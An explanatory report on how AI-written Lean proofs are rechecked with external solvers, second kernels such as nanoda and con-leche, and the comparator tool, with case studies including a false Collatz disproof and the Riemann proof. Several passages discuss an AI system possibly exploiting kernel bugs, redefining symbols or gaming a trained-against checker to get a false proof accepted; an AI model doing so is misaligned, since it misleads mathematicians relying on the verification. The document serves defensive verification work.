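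The other test mentioned earlier, feeding in known falsehoods, works only if a statement uses the faulty translation rule in a way that exposes the error. For example, x − y + y = x is true under the added hypothesis y ≤ x, so that version would not reveal an error in how subtraction is translated.

The same kind of test can expose faults in the software around a solver. hurdy-gurdy searched a certificate checker's output for "VERIFIED", but the checker reported failure as "NOT VERIFIED", so every certificate appeared to pass. Kirsch's system found the bug, which valid certificates could not have revealed, by submitting a bogus proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

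## Can outside solvers give a second opinion on an AI-written proof?

A theorem that needs a long proof is usually too hard for an external solver, but the individual steps are easier. Someone who receives an AI-written Lean proof can split it into steps, translate each one together with the premises it uses, and have a solver prove it from scratch. The solver does not use the Lean kernel's justification for the step, so it would not simply repeat a mistake in the kernel.

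### Splitting a proof into solver problems

Suppose an AI system proves in three steps that, for natural numbers x and y, if x ≤ y, y ≤ x + 1 and x ≠ y, then y − x = 1.

| Step | Conclusion | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x < y | x ≤ y, x ≠ y |
| 2 | y = x + 1 | x < y, y ≤ x + 1 |
| 3 | y − x = 1 | y = x + 1 |

For step 2, the translator adds type guards and negates the conclusion, so the solver receives five assertions:

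x ≥ 0

y ≥ 0

x < y

y ≤ x + 1

y ≠ x + 1

No integers satisfy all five, because x < y means y is at least x + 1. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which confirms the step.

A proof can be wrong even when every step passes. Suppose the AI system drops the hypothesis x ≠ y and instead derives x < y in step 1 from y = x + 1. A solver would confirm all three steps, but the theorem is now false, since y − x is 0 when x = y. The proof is circular because steps 1 and 2 rely on each other. A checking tool must therefore also check that the steps contain no loops, start from the theorem's hypotheses and end with its conclusion.

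The tool also has to track temporary assumptions. A proof by contradiction assumes the opposite of its goal, and the steps that follow hold only under that assumption. The tool has to send the assumption to the solver as an extra premise and check that the proof later discharges it. In a proof by induction, a solver can confirm the base case and the induction step. First-order logic cannot state the induction principle for all properties at once, so the translator has to supply the instance needed to derive the conclusion from these two parts.

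This approach began with GDV, the verifier used in the Mizar experiment. Geoff Sutcliffe described it in 2006 as a checker for the output of automated provers. TPTP's *Implementation and Testing* reports that GDV found errors that testers had inserted into existing proofs, but that no library of faulty proofs was available for wider tests.

Mizar users could also check single steps on demand. *Automated Reasoning and Presentation Support for Formalizing Mathematics in Mizar* (2010) describes how a reader can click on the word `by` in a proof to have the prover EP try to prove that step within a few seconds. The paper suggests this for readers who suspect a bug in Mizar or a gap in the translation. A proof from EP would count against both suspicions for that step, but if EP failed, the reader would not know which suspicion was right.

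### How Nörgler checks a proof

*A light-weight proof checker for TSTP refutations*, by Taprogge, Sariyanto and Steen, describes their newer tool, Nörgler, which extends GDV's method. For each inference, Nörgler gives E or Vampire the cited formulas as axioms and the conclusion as the conjecture. It can also run Mace4, a program that searches for counterexamples. It then reports that the proof is good or bad, or that the result is unknown.

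Two short incorrect proofs show why the structural checks matter. In the first, the conjecture is "false". The proof should negate the conjecture and derive a contradiction, but it uses the conjecture itself as a premise and concludes "false", which is a valid inference because "false" follows from itself. The second proof starts from the axiom "true", adds its negation under a label meant for negating the conjecture, and derives a contradiction from the two. GDV accepted both proofs until its maintainers added the missing checks after discussions with Nörgler's developers.

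Taprogge and colleagues tested the tools on 1,976 proofs by the provers Otter and PyRes. They also made 1,952 falsified proofs by randomly changing formulas, for example by negating part of one. Each call to a prover had a 10-second limit.

| Set-up | Original proofs confirmed | Falsified proofs rejected | Average time per original proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nörgler with E | 1,972 | 1,845 | 0.15 s |
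| Nörgler with Vampire | 1,968 | 1,863 | 0.31 s |
| Nörgler with E and Vampire | 1,972 | 1,907 | 0.13 s |
| Nörgler with E and Mace4 | 1,972 | 1,952 | 0.13 s |
| GDV with E | 1,972 | 1,845 | 0.54 s |

The two combined set-ups also save time by checking several steps at once. All the tools rejected the same four original proofs because of an error in converting Otter's output to the TPTP format. This translation error occurred even though the proofs were already in first-order logic.

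No set-up accepted a falsified proof, but this was largely because of how the test was designed. When GDV accepted a falsified proof, Taprogge and colleagues generated new versions until GDV did not accept one. The test therefore measures how often the tools can positively reject a bad proof rather than reach no verdict. It provides little evidence about errors that GDV's method would miss.

Some of the proofs counted as confirmed also contain steps that Nörgler skipped. From "some x has P", a prover may introduce a name c and write "c has P". This does not follow logically from the premise, but it is harmless if c is new. Nörgler can check such a step only if the prover records it separately and in enough detail. PyRes does not, and 84 of the proofs contain such steps. Lean proofs often name an object in the same way, so a tool that splits them would have to treat "c has P" as a temporary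 assumption.

The *ProoVer-2026* competition in July 2026 set a harder test. According to its call, verifiers would have 30 seconds for each of 50 valid proofs and 50 "evil" ones with deliberate, tricky errors. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that GAPT, developed at the university, was recognised as the best proof checker.

### Uses on AI-written proofs

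Published uses on AI-written mathematics are smaller in scale. *Case study* (2026) describes a partly AI-written proof of the irrationality of √2 in LPTP, a proof assistant for logic programs. Anthropic's model Claude generated lemmas, and LPTP's checker accepted some immediately and others after a few corrections. The team also translated LPTP's axioms into first-order logic so that they could use the external provers Vampire and E.

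The project had the formal proof, checker and translation to outside provers needed for a second opinion. But it relied on LPTP's own checker to separate correct proofs from wrong ones. That checker also reports the first incorrect step, which helps the model repair its proof.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) applies Vampire to individual reasoning steps by language models. The method translates a step's premises and conclusion into TPTP, and Vampire tries to prove that the conclusion follows. Because the translation starts from ordinary language, there is also a risk that the formal version may not match the original meaning.

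*HERMES* (2025) also checks one step at a time, but through Lean instead of an external solver. The model writes a step in English with its context, and a prover model tries to prove a Lean version. If Lean can't settle the step, the tool labels it a "verification failure" rather than "incorrect".

No published experiment appears to have used external solvers to check a large, finished AI-written Lean proof step by step. The best available evidence of how well this would work therefore comes from Mizar and from automated provers.

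### What each answer shows

If the translation is sound and the solver is right, a success shows that the step's conclusion follows from its premises. If the translation is unsound, the solver could succeed even when the conclusion doesn't follow. *ATP and Presentation Service for Mizar Formalizations* (Urban, Rudnicki and Sutcliffe, 2011) describes the translation from Mizar as sound, so the 99.8% success rate is evidence for the Mizar steps.

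In step 3 of the small theorem, a translator that replaced Lean's subtraction with integer subtraction would do no harm, because y = x + 1 guarantees that y − x is positive. But the same translator would let a solver confirm the false claim that x − y + y = x for all natural numbers. Checking many steps like step 3 would not reveal this fault.

A false step can also pass if its premises contradict each other. GDV can use a model finder to check whether a step's premises can all be true together. Nörgler omits this check because any conclusion follows validly from contradictory premises. In a translated proof, the check is worth restoring for the library theorems and the translator's own axioms, since the translator may have introduced the contradiction.

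In Nörgler's setting, the proof is already in the prover's logic, so a counterexample is decisive. After a translation from Lean, a counterexample may exist only because the translator left out a definition or a premise, so the recipient should try it in Lean before rejecting the step.

A solver's timeout is weak evidence about whether a proof step is correct. According to *Testing a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (2017), a paper on the prover Vampire, an independent solver may fail to check a step because the step is too hard or because it uses features that the solver's language lacks. For hard steps, the paper suggests using an earlier, more trusted version of the same prover, but notes that this makes the check less independent.

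The steps that a solver cannot express are also unlikely to be a random sample of the proof's steps. The Lean kernel bug of July 2026 involved a missing check on certain type definitions, and first-order translations lose much of Lean's type theory. A step that exploited such a bug could easily come back as "unknown". A recipient who ignored unknown results because most are harmless would then miss the kind of error the check was meant to find.

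### How much of a proof could solvers cover?

The published success rates differ mainly because the tasks differ. *Theorem Proving in Large Formal Mathematics as an Emerging AI Field* notes that whole Mizar proofs can be quite hard for automated provers, while the 99.8% success rate is for the smallest steps that a Mizar author writes. Nörgler also confirmed 99.8% of the proofs it checked, but those proofs came from provers that take small first-order steps. When Lean-auto sent whole Mathlib theorems to a prover, the success rate was 36.6%.

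An AI-written Lean proof probably falls between these cases. Its named lemmas resemble the Mathlib theorems, and the intermediate claims inside a lemma are closer to Mizar's steps. Splitting the proof further makes each problem easier only up to a point. At the lowest level, many of the kernel's steps check that one expression computes to another or that a term has a certain dependent type, and a solver's logic may have no way to express these facts.

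The 17-million-line AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 illustrates what these rates would mean for a very long proof. If every ten lines made one step, which is an invented figure, the proof would have 1.7 million steps. A success rate of 99.8% would leave 3,400 of them unconfirmed, and a rate of 36.6% would leave almost 1.1 million.

Computing time would be a smaller problem. Even if every step took a full 10 seconds, the solver runs would take about 197 days on one processor, or roughly a day on 200 processors. A team of experts could perhaps examine 3,400 leftover steps, but not a million.

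### Two solvers behind one translator

Running a second solver helps protect the check against solver bugs. Coltellacci (2025), in *Reconstructing SMT Proofs in Lambdapi*, notes that the SMT competition uncovers disagreements between solvers every year. Sutcliffe (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, describes how the organisers test first-order provers for soundness before the contest by submitting statements that are not theorems. A prover that claims to prove one must be repaired or withdrawn.

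But two solvers that read the same file share every error in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a step is false. The translator has a 1 in 100 chance of turning it into something provable, and each solver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly answering "unsatisfiable". Suppose also that these errors are independent of each other. With one solver, the false step passes if either the translator or the solver errs:

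1 − 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.0110

If two solvers must agree, they would both have to err on a correctly translated step, which has a chance of one in a million. The translator's error remains:

1 − 0.99 × 0.999999 ≈ 0.0100

The table adds three other arrangements, using the same invented rates.

| Arrangement | False steps accepted per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| One translator, one solver | 110 |
| One translator, two solvers that must agree | 100 |
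| One translator, two solvers, either may confirm | 120 |
| Two translators that share half their errors, each with its own solver | 50 |
| Two fully independent translators, each with its own solver | 1.2 |

The third row matters because people often add solvers to confirm more steps and accept a step if any solver confirms it. Each added solver also gives a false step another chance to pass.

A second translator helps far more, provided it shares no code or assumptions with the first. Independence from Lean matters too. Lean-auto runs inside Lean and relies on it to recognise expressions that are equal by computation, so a solver check built on Lean-auto is not completely separate from the system it is supposed to check.

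Assuming that the kernel and the translator err independently would overstate the check's reliability if the AI system had been trained against it. Training would reward the system for finding steps that both handle wrongly, and random error rates do not describe such a search.

### What the steps cannot reveal

Even a perfect check of every step can't show that the main theorem is the intended one. Rute (2025) raised this problem in *Checking large AI generated projects*, after an AI system called Gauss produced a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, a precise estimate of the number of primes below a given number. A faulty definition, or code that redefines a familiar symbol, can change what the theorem means. A sound translator would carry the altered meaning into the solver's file, and the solver would confirm the steps of a proof of the wrong theorem.

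Rute proposes that people inspect the statement in a separate file while a program checks that the full proof matches it. Volunteers later applied much the same remedy to the Riemann hypothesis. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) also has a person compare the premises and conclusion of the Lean code with those of the model's written proof. The paper warns that people would find it extremely difficult to catch a wrong proof once they knew a proof assistant had checked it. A second approval from a solver could make them even less careful.

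The recipient also needs a guarantee that the confirmed steps together prove the delivered theorem. For TPTP proofs, Nörgler can check that every formula taken from the original problem is an exact copy and that the proof adds no axioms. A tool for Lean would need the same checks on both sides of the translation. Otherwise it might confirm the extracted steps but miss a lemma it had failed to extract, or end with a conclusion slightly weaker than the theorem.

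In its current form, Nörgler could not take over this part because it does not yet support formulas marked as temporary assumptions. GDV's developers added such support for the Mizar experiment. A translator could avoid the problem by attaching the assumptions to each conclusion, so that "y = x + 1, assuming x < y" becomes "if x < y, then y = x + 1".

### Making the second opinion worth having

The recipient should choose the translator and its settings rather than accept them from whoever supplied the proof. A proof file might include its own encodings, which crush allows, and a careless or malicious encoding could make a false step provable. The recipient should remove such encodings or examine them separately.

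The check also needs a record that others can inspect. Jiang and colleagues argue that an assessment of AI mathematics should cover the tool configuration, proof environment, intermediate files, human interventions and review history. For a solver check, that would mean keeping each translated file, the premises and assumptions it contains, the translator and solver versions, the time limit and the solver's answer. If someone later found a fault in how subtraction was translated, they could search the files for the affected steps and rerun only those.

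Jiang and colleagues also distinguish between rebuilding a formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and independently reconstructing its argument. Step-by-step checking is closest to reconstruction, but only in part, because the solver independently justifies steps that the AI system chose.

A recipient who has only a record of the solver's answers must still trust the solver, so they should also ask for certificates. *Proof Verification with GDV and LambdaPi* (Sutcliffe, Blanqui and Burel, 2025) describes GDV-LP, an extension of GDV in which the prover ZenonModulo writes a formal proof of each step it confirms. Lambdapi, a small proof assistant designed to express the logics of many systems, then checks these proofs. TPTP's *GDV + LambdaPi = GDV-LP* lists large-scale testing and the steps that introduce new names as unfinished work.

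A prover can also produce formal proofs of its own steps, so no other prover has to find them again. In *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic*, Taprogge, Blanqui and Steen (2026) did this for Leo-III, a prover whose logic allows variables to range over functions. They proved Lambdapi theorems that justify Leo-III's inference rules, then extended Leo-III to write a Lambdapi script for each step that uses a supported rule.

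The scripts have to justify changes that Leo-III makes without recording them. For example, Leo-III may derive "A or B" but write it down as "B or A", and Lambdapi then needs a proof that the order does not matter.

The extended Leo-III produced proofs for 1,784 problems, containing 35,578 steps. It wrote checkable scripts for 28,512 of these steps, or about 80%, and Lambdapi accepted all of them. Checking took 0.76 seconds per proof on average. Leo-III entered the remaining steps as axioms, mostly because they combined several rules or used rules the extension does not yet support.

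The 80% is a share of steps, not of complete proofs. An average proof had about 20 steps, four of which Lambdapi accepted without checking. A single assumed step leaves the conclusion unproved, so the share of fully checked proofs could be much lower. Taprogge and colleagues have encoded all the rules by hand and expect to cover more of them automatically.

The work also exposed bugs in Leo-III. Some of its certificates left out definitions that a checker needs. A more serious bug affected unification, the process of choosing values for variables so that two expressions become identical. For example, f(x) and f(3) match if x is 3, but f(2) and f(3) cannot match. One of Leo-III's rules could produce invalid matches and therefore unsound steps. People had already proved the rules sound on paper, so only a check of the program's output was likely to find this bug.

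With certificates like these, the recipient no longer has to trust the solver, but still has to trust the translator. In the invented example above, perfect certificates would reduce accepted false steps from 110 to 100 per 10,000. Leo-III's Lambdapi encoding includes an axiom that every type has an element. This is correct for Leo-III's logic but not for Lean's, so Lambdapi could also miss the earlier error about empty types. To rule that out, the recipient has to rebuild the step as a proof of the original Lean statement and have a Lean kernel check it.

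## How are AI-written proofs rechecked without a solver?

A Lean proof term contains every step, so a recipient can export it and run it through a second kernel, without proof search or translation into a simpler logic. For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the Lean Language Reference recommends `comparator`, which also checks that the proof establishes the intended theorem. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalisation uses `comparator` to verify submissions.

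### How comparator works

The recipient first writes a challenge file, which states the theorem without proving it. For the small theorem about x + y = 0, the file could contain one line:

```
theorem sum_zero (x y : Nat) (h : x + y = 0) : x = 0 := sorry
```

The AI system returns a solution file with the same theorem, but with a real proof, such as `by omega`, instead of `sorry`. The recipient also lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. Lean's *Comparator* describes the next steps.

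Compiling a Lean file can run any code its author put in it, so the tool builds each file in a sandbox, which limits what a program can change on the computer. The recipient must not have compiled the solution outside the sandbox earlier, because its code could have rewritten the challenge file.

A separate program then exports each compiled file as plain data that cannot run. Each line defines one small piece, such as the application of a function to an argument, and refers to earlier pieces by number. comparator avoids loading Lean's own compiled files, because a skilled attacker could use them to attack the checking program.

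Next, comparator checks that the theorem has the same statement in both exports, and that every definition the statement uses, directly or indirectly, is also the same. If the solution file redefined + so that x + y meant x, the theorem would look unchanged but would mean only that x = 0 implies x = 0. The two definitions of + would differ, so comparator would reject the solution.

Finally, the tool checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and replays the whole solution in Lean's kernel. With the `--paranoid` option, it also runs several kernels that other people wrote, and all of them must accept the solution.

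Some challenges require the solution to supply a definition as well as a proof, and a person still has to check these solutions. For example, a challenge might pose the question of whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by asking for a proposition P and a proof that the hypothesis holds exactly when P does. The intended answer is P = True or P = False, but a solution could define P as the Riemann hypothesis itself, which would make the proof trivial.

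The export is also a translation, but only into another notation for the same logic. `Fin n` remains a type that depends on n, an empty type stays empty, and subtraction keeps its Lean definition. An exporter could still have a bug, such as writing two different definitions the same way, and comparator could then miss the difference.

### The kernels

Lean now ships with five kernels.

| Kernel | Language | Correctness proof |
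|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | None |
| nanoda | Rust | None |
| lean4lean | Lean | Partial |
| con-leche | Lean | Complete for its algorithm, assuming set theory is consistent |
| con-ron | Rust | Proof that it follows con-leche's algorithm |

Chris Bailey developed nanoda independently. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean stays close to the official kernel's code, so proving lean4lean correct would also reveal errors in the official design.

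Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. According to de Moura, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Roughly, the model represents each type as a set and each term of that type as an element of the set. A proof of a proposition is a term whose type is that proposition. The model represents the proposition "false" as the empty set, so it can't contain a proof of "false", because the empty set has no elements.

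This argument assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner as some reassurance for mathematicians. The paper encodes a close relative of Lean's logic in standard set theory with extra axioms for very large infinite sets.

The official kernel checked con-leche's correctness proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have caused it to accept a faulty proof. The proof also does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code, or the supporting code that handles tasks such as arithmetic on large numbers. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, producing con-ron, and a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. A compiler error could now cause both kernels to accept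 a faulty proof only if the Lean and Rust compilers, or their supporting code, failed in matching ways.

The correctness proof does not slow con-leche down. On Mathlib it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted Lean "disproof" mentioned earlier, which passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda.

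*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that nanoda made the check that the official kernel lacked, but it had a different bug, and the invalid proof exploited both. nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for about a week, so users with the latest version were safe. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because Carneiro had ported that part of the code.

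Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of receiving a short example of the bug on 28 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the bug also worked through comparator, so users needed a current version of nanoda too. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Either way, published bug reports can help an attacker against recipients who have not updated their checkers.

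In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) used the incident to question the whole approach. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and in this case the second checker had also failed.

Evidence on the other side came two days later. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more faults, and de Moura reports that nanoda caught every one it found. This shows that two separately written kernels can have largely different faults, though deliberate tests like these do not show how often a second kernel catches errors in ordinary use.

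The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes from this period. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, and two of those could affect people who used comparator without an external kernel. The others needed malicious code running alongside the kernel, which comparator prevents by checking an export. Patrick Hulin found one of the five bugs earlier in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

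Paulson would rather make kernels smaller. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to construct their elements. The July bug was in the code for these rules. Systems such as HOL Light derive such types from a few axioms outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation cannot create a contradiction. Candle, a version of HOL Light, also has a correctness proof.

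Lean's developers have begun to move in a similar direction. They are simplifying the kernel's logic, and Breitner has written a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones. The tool also proves that the constructed types obey the expected rules.

The bugs raised the concern that an AI system might exploit a kernel instead of finding a real proof. In December 2026, Breitner called this concern theoretical. He had not seen any AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being explicitly asked to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because an exploit that every kernel accepted might go unnoticed.

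### Checking the Riemann proof

Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks as they finished that day. All 175,187 files compiled, and the axiom audit found only Lean's three standard axioms. The exported proof took up 61.6 gigabytes.

nanoda accepted the whole export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads. con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads and accepted all 1.47 million declarations, the definitions and theorems that make up the proof. It also includes one of the two tools that confirmed the statement, the other being comparator.

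Some kernels did not finish checking the proof at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean did not support one of the proof's type definitions, so they gave no verdict. A newer version of con-leche did support it. lean4lean reached its default step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. Kernels, like solvers, can fail for practical reasons, but each failure here had a known cause, and con-leche and lean4lean reached a verdict the same day.

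The single-threaded official kernel was still checking the export that evening. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, the official kernel, con-ron and several kernels from other developers had all accepted the proof by the next day. Dozens of people had also compiled the source code and obtained the same export.

A reader can check the statement in a few minutes, because Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis is only two lines long. Under that definition, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is a negative even number, where the zeros are already known, or s = 1, where the usual function has no value. The reader still relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function.

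### Compiling millions of lines

The Riemann proof is not the largest Lean project. The sizes below come from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) and de Moura.

| Lean project | Lines |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, with an outside force | 230,000 |
| Alpöge's Navier–Stokes proof, without a force | 600,000 |
| Mathlib, for comparison | 2.5 million |
| Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million |
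| Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 17 million |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | over 50 million |

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines of code in a sandbox and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. Few readers have such a machine, and a check is less independent when the proof's author supplies the hardware.

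An export reduces this problem. Sutherland published the one for the Riemann proof, and con-leche can check it with about 50 gigabytes of memory without compiling the original code. The recipient does not have to trust whoever made the export, because the export is itself a proof if its theorem matches the challenge and the kernels are right to accept it.

In October, de Moura wrote that the current method of rechecking proofs with external kernels could not handle the largest developments, and that people were already proposing libraries of over a billion lines. The Lean FRO wants a more compact export format and kernels that recheck only what has changed.

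### Reading the statement

The kernels establish only that the formal theorem has a proof. In November, Buzzard examined the Lean code that OpenAI had released with its 722 mathematics papers. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result.

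Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining proofs to fail, but nobody had yet checked them all systematically. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Even a complete formal theorem can be hard to read. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

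He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. A slip often makes a statement false, as in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a false statement should have no proof. But a slip can also make a theorem weaker or easier to prove than intended, and in that case a proof is no evidence that the statement is right.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has caused several disputes of this kind. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17.

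One dispute is about the choice of problem, since most people understand the Navier-Stokes question to be about a fluid without such a force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

As of September, human reviewers had not finished checking whether the Lean theorem matches the theorem in OpenAI's 166-page report.

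Bastounis and colleagues raise a separate objection, about whether the two proofs match, not whether the two statements do. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. This result is about all possible texts, so it does not prevent experts from settling what a particular theorem means, though running more kernels would not help them do so.

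### Translating the proof into another proof assistant

A recipient who doubts Lean's logic itself could translate the finished proof into a different proof assistant. Like translation to a solver, this changes the logic, but it keeps the proof, so no new proof search is needed.

Translation is easiest between systems with similar logics. The HOL family, which includes HOL Light, has a common exchange format called OpenTheory, which has its own checkers. Developers have also written direct translators from HOL systems to Isabelle, Rocq and others. Connecting every pair of ten proof assistants in both directions would take 90 such translators.

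Taprogge and colleagues recommend a shared framework instead. With ten systems, each would need only one translator into the framework and one out of it. Their example is Dedukti, a small language for describing other logics. Lambdapi extends Dedukti, and developers have written tools that translate libraries from Rocq, HOL Light, PVS and other systems into Dedukti.

To describe a logic in Dedukti, a developer declares its symbols and adds rewrite rules. For natural numbers, where S(y) means the number after y, two rules define addition:

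x + 0 ↪ x

x + S(y) ↪ S(x + y)

With these rules, Dedukti can reduce 2 + 2 to 4 by computation, so a proof does not have to spell out the steps. Many steps in Rocq and Lean proofs rely on such computation. A plain first-order translation would have to turn it into explicit reasoning.

The rules become part of the trusted base. If a developer added the rule x − y + y ↪ x for natural numbers, Dedukti would accept the false theorem from the earlier examples. The encoding of the higher-order logic that Taprogge and colleagues use has been proved correct. The recipient must also check that the translated statement means the same as the original, since two proof assistants may define concepts such as the real numbers differently.

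Breitner tried a version of this for Lean before writing con-leche. Starting on 30 July, he used Claude to modify nanoda so that it justified each of its steps in a small proof system for set theory. When the kernel simplified one expression to another, it also had to prove that both stood for the same set. This would have produced a separate proof in set theory for each Lean proof that nanoda accepted.

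The prototype handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. It had to carry large set-theoretic formulas through the check, and it often repeated work just to supply facts the proofs needed. Breitner abandoned it and later proved the kernel correct once and for all.

### A second kernel or a second solver?

The three methods differ in what they can check and in what they share with the original check.

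| | Second Lean kernel | Another proof assistant | External solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it treats the proof | Checks every step | Checks every step it can translate | Searches for a new proof of each step |
| What a failure means | Usually an invalid proof or an unsupported feature | Possibly a gap in the translation | Often only that the search ran out of time |
| What could hide an error | A flaw in Lean's logic or the exporter, or bugs in every kernel | A wrong encoding of Lean's logic | A wrong translation or a solver bug |

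Current kernels accepted every declaration in the Riemann proof, while solvers' success rates have ranged from about 37% on whole Mathlib theorems to 99.8% on small Mizar steps. Kernels can also reject a faulty proof outright, which is more useful than a timeout. An up-to-date version of nanoda should reject the Collatz disproof, whereas a solver might only return "unknown".

Kernels also take less computing time than solvers. Con-leche used about 3.5 hours of processor time on the Riemann proof, assuming all its threads were busy throughout, and nanoda used about 37 hours. The earlier estimate for a solver check of the same proof was up to 197 days, although that was a worst case based on an invented number of steps.

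A solver's main contribution is independence, because it does not use the original justification and works in a different logic. Kernels can share bugs or algorithms. lean4lean had the same July bug as the official kernel, and con-ron repeats con-leche's algorithm, so acceptance by all five kernels does not count as five independent checks. nanoda and con-leche are better complements to the official kernel, since nanoda has separate code and con-leche has a correctness proof.

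con-leche's proof also reduces the advantage of using a solver. Before con-leche, a flaw in Lean's logic could have caused every correct Lean kernel to accept a false theorem, and checking in another logic was one of the few ways to look for such a flaw. The proof rules out such a flaw in everything con-leche accepts, provided that set theory is consistent and the proof is right. No comparable proof covers a Lean-to-solver translator's whole path from the Lean statement to the solver's file.
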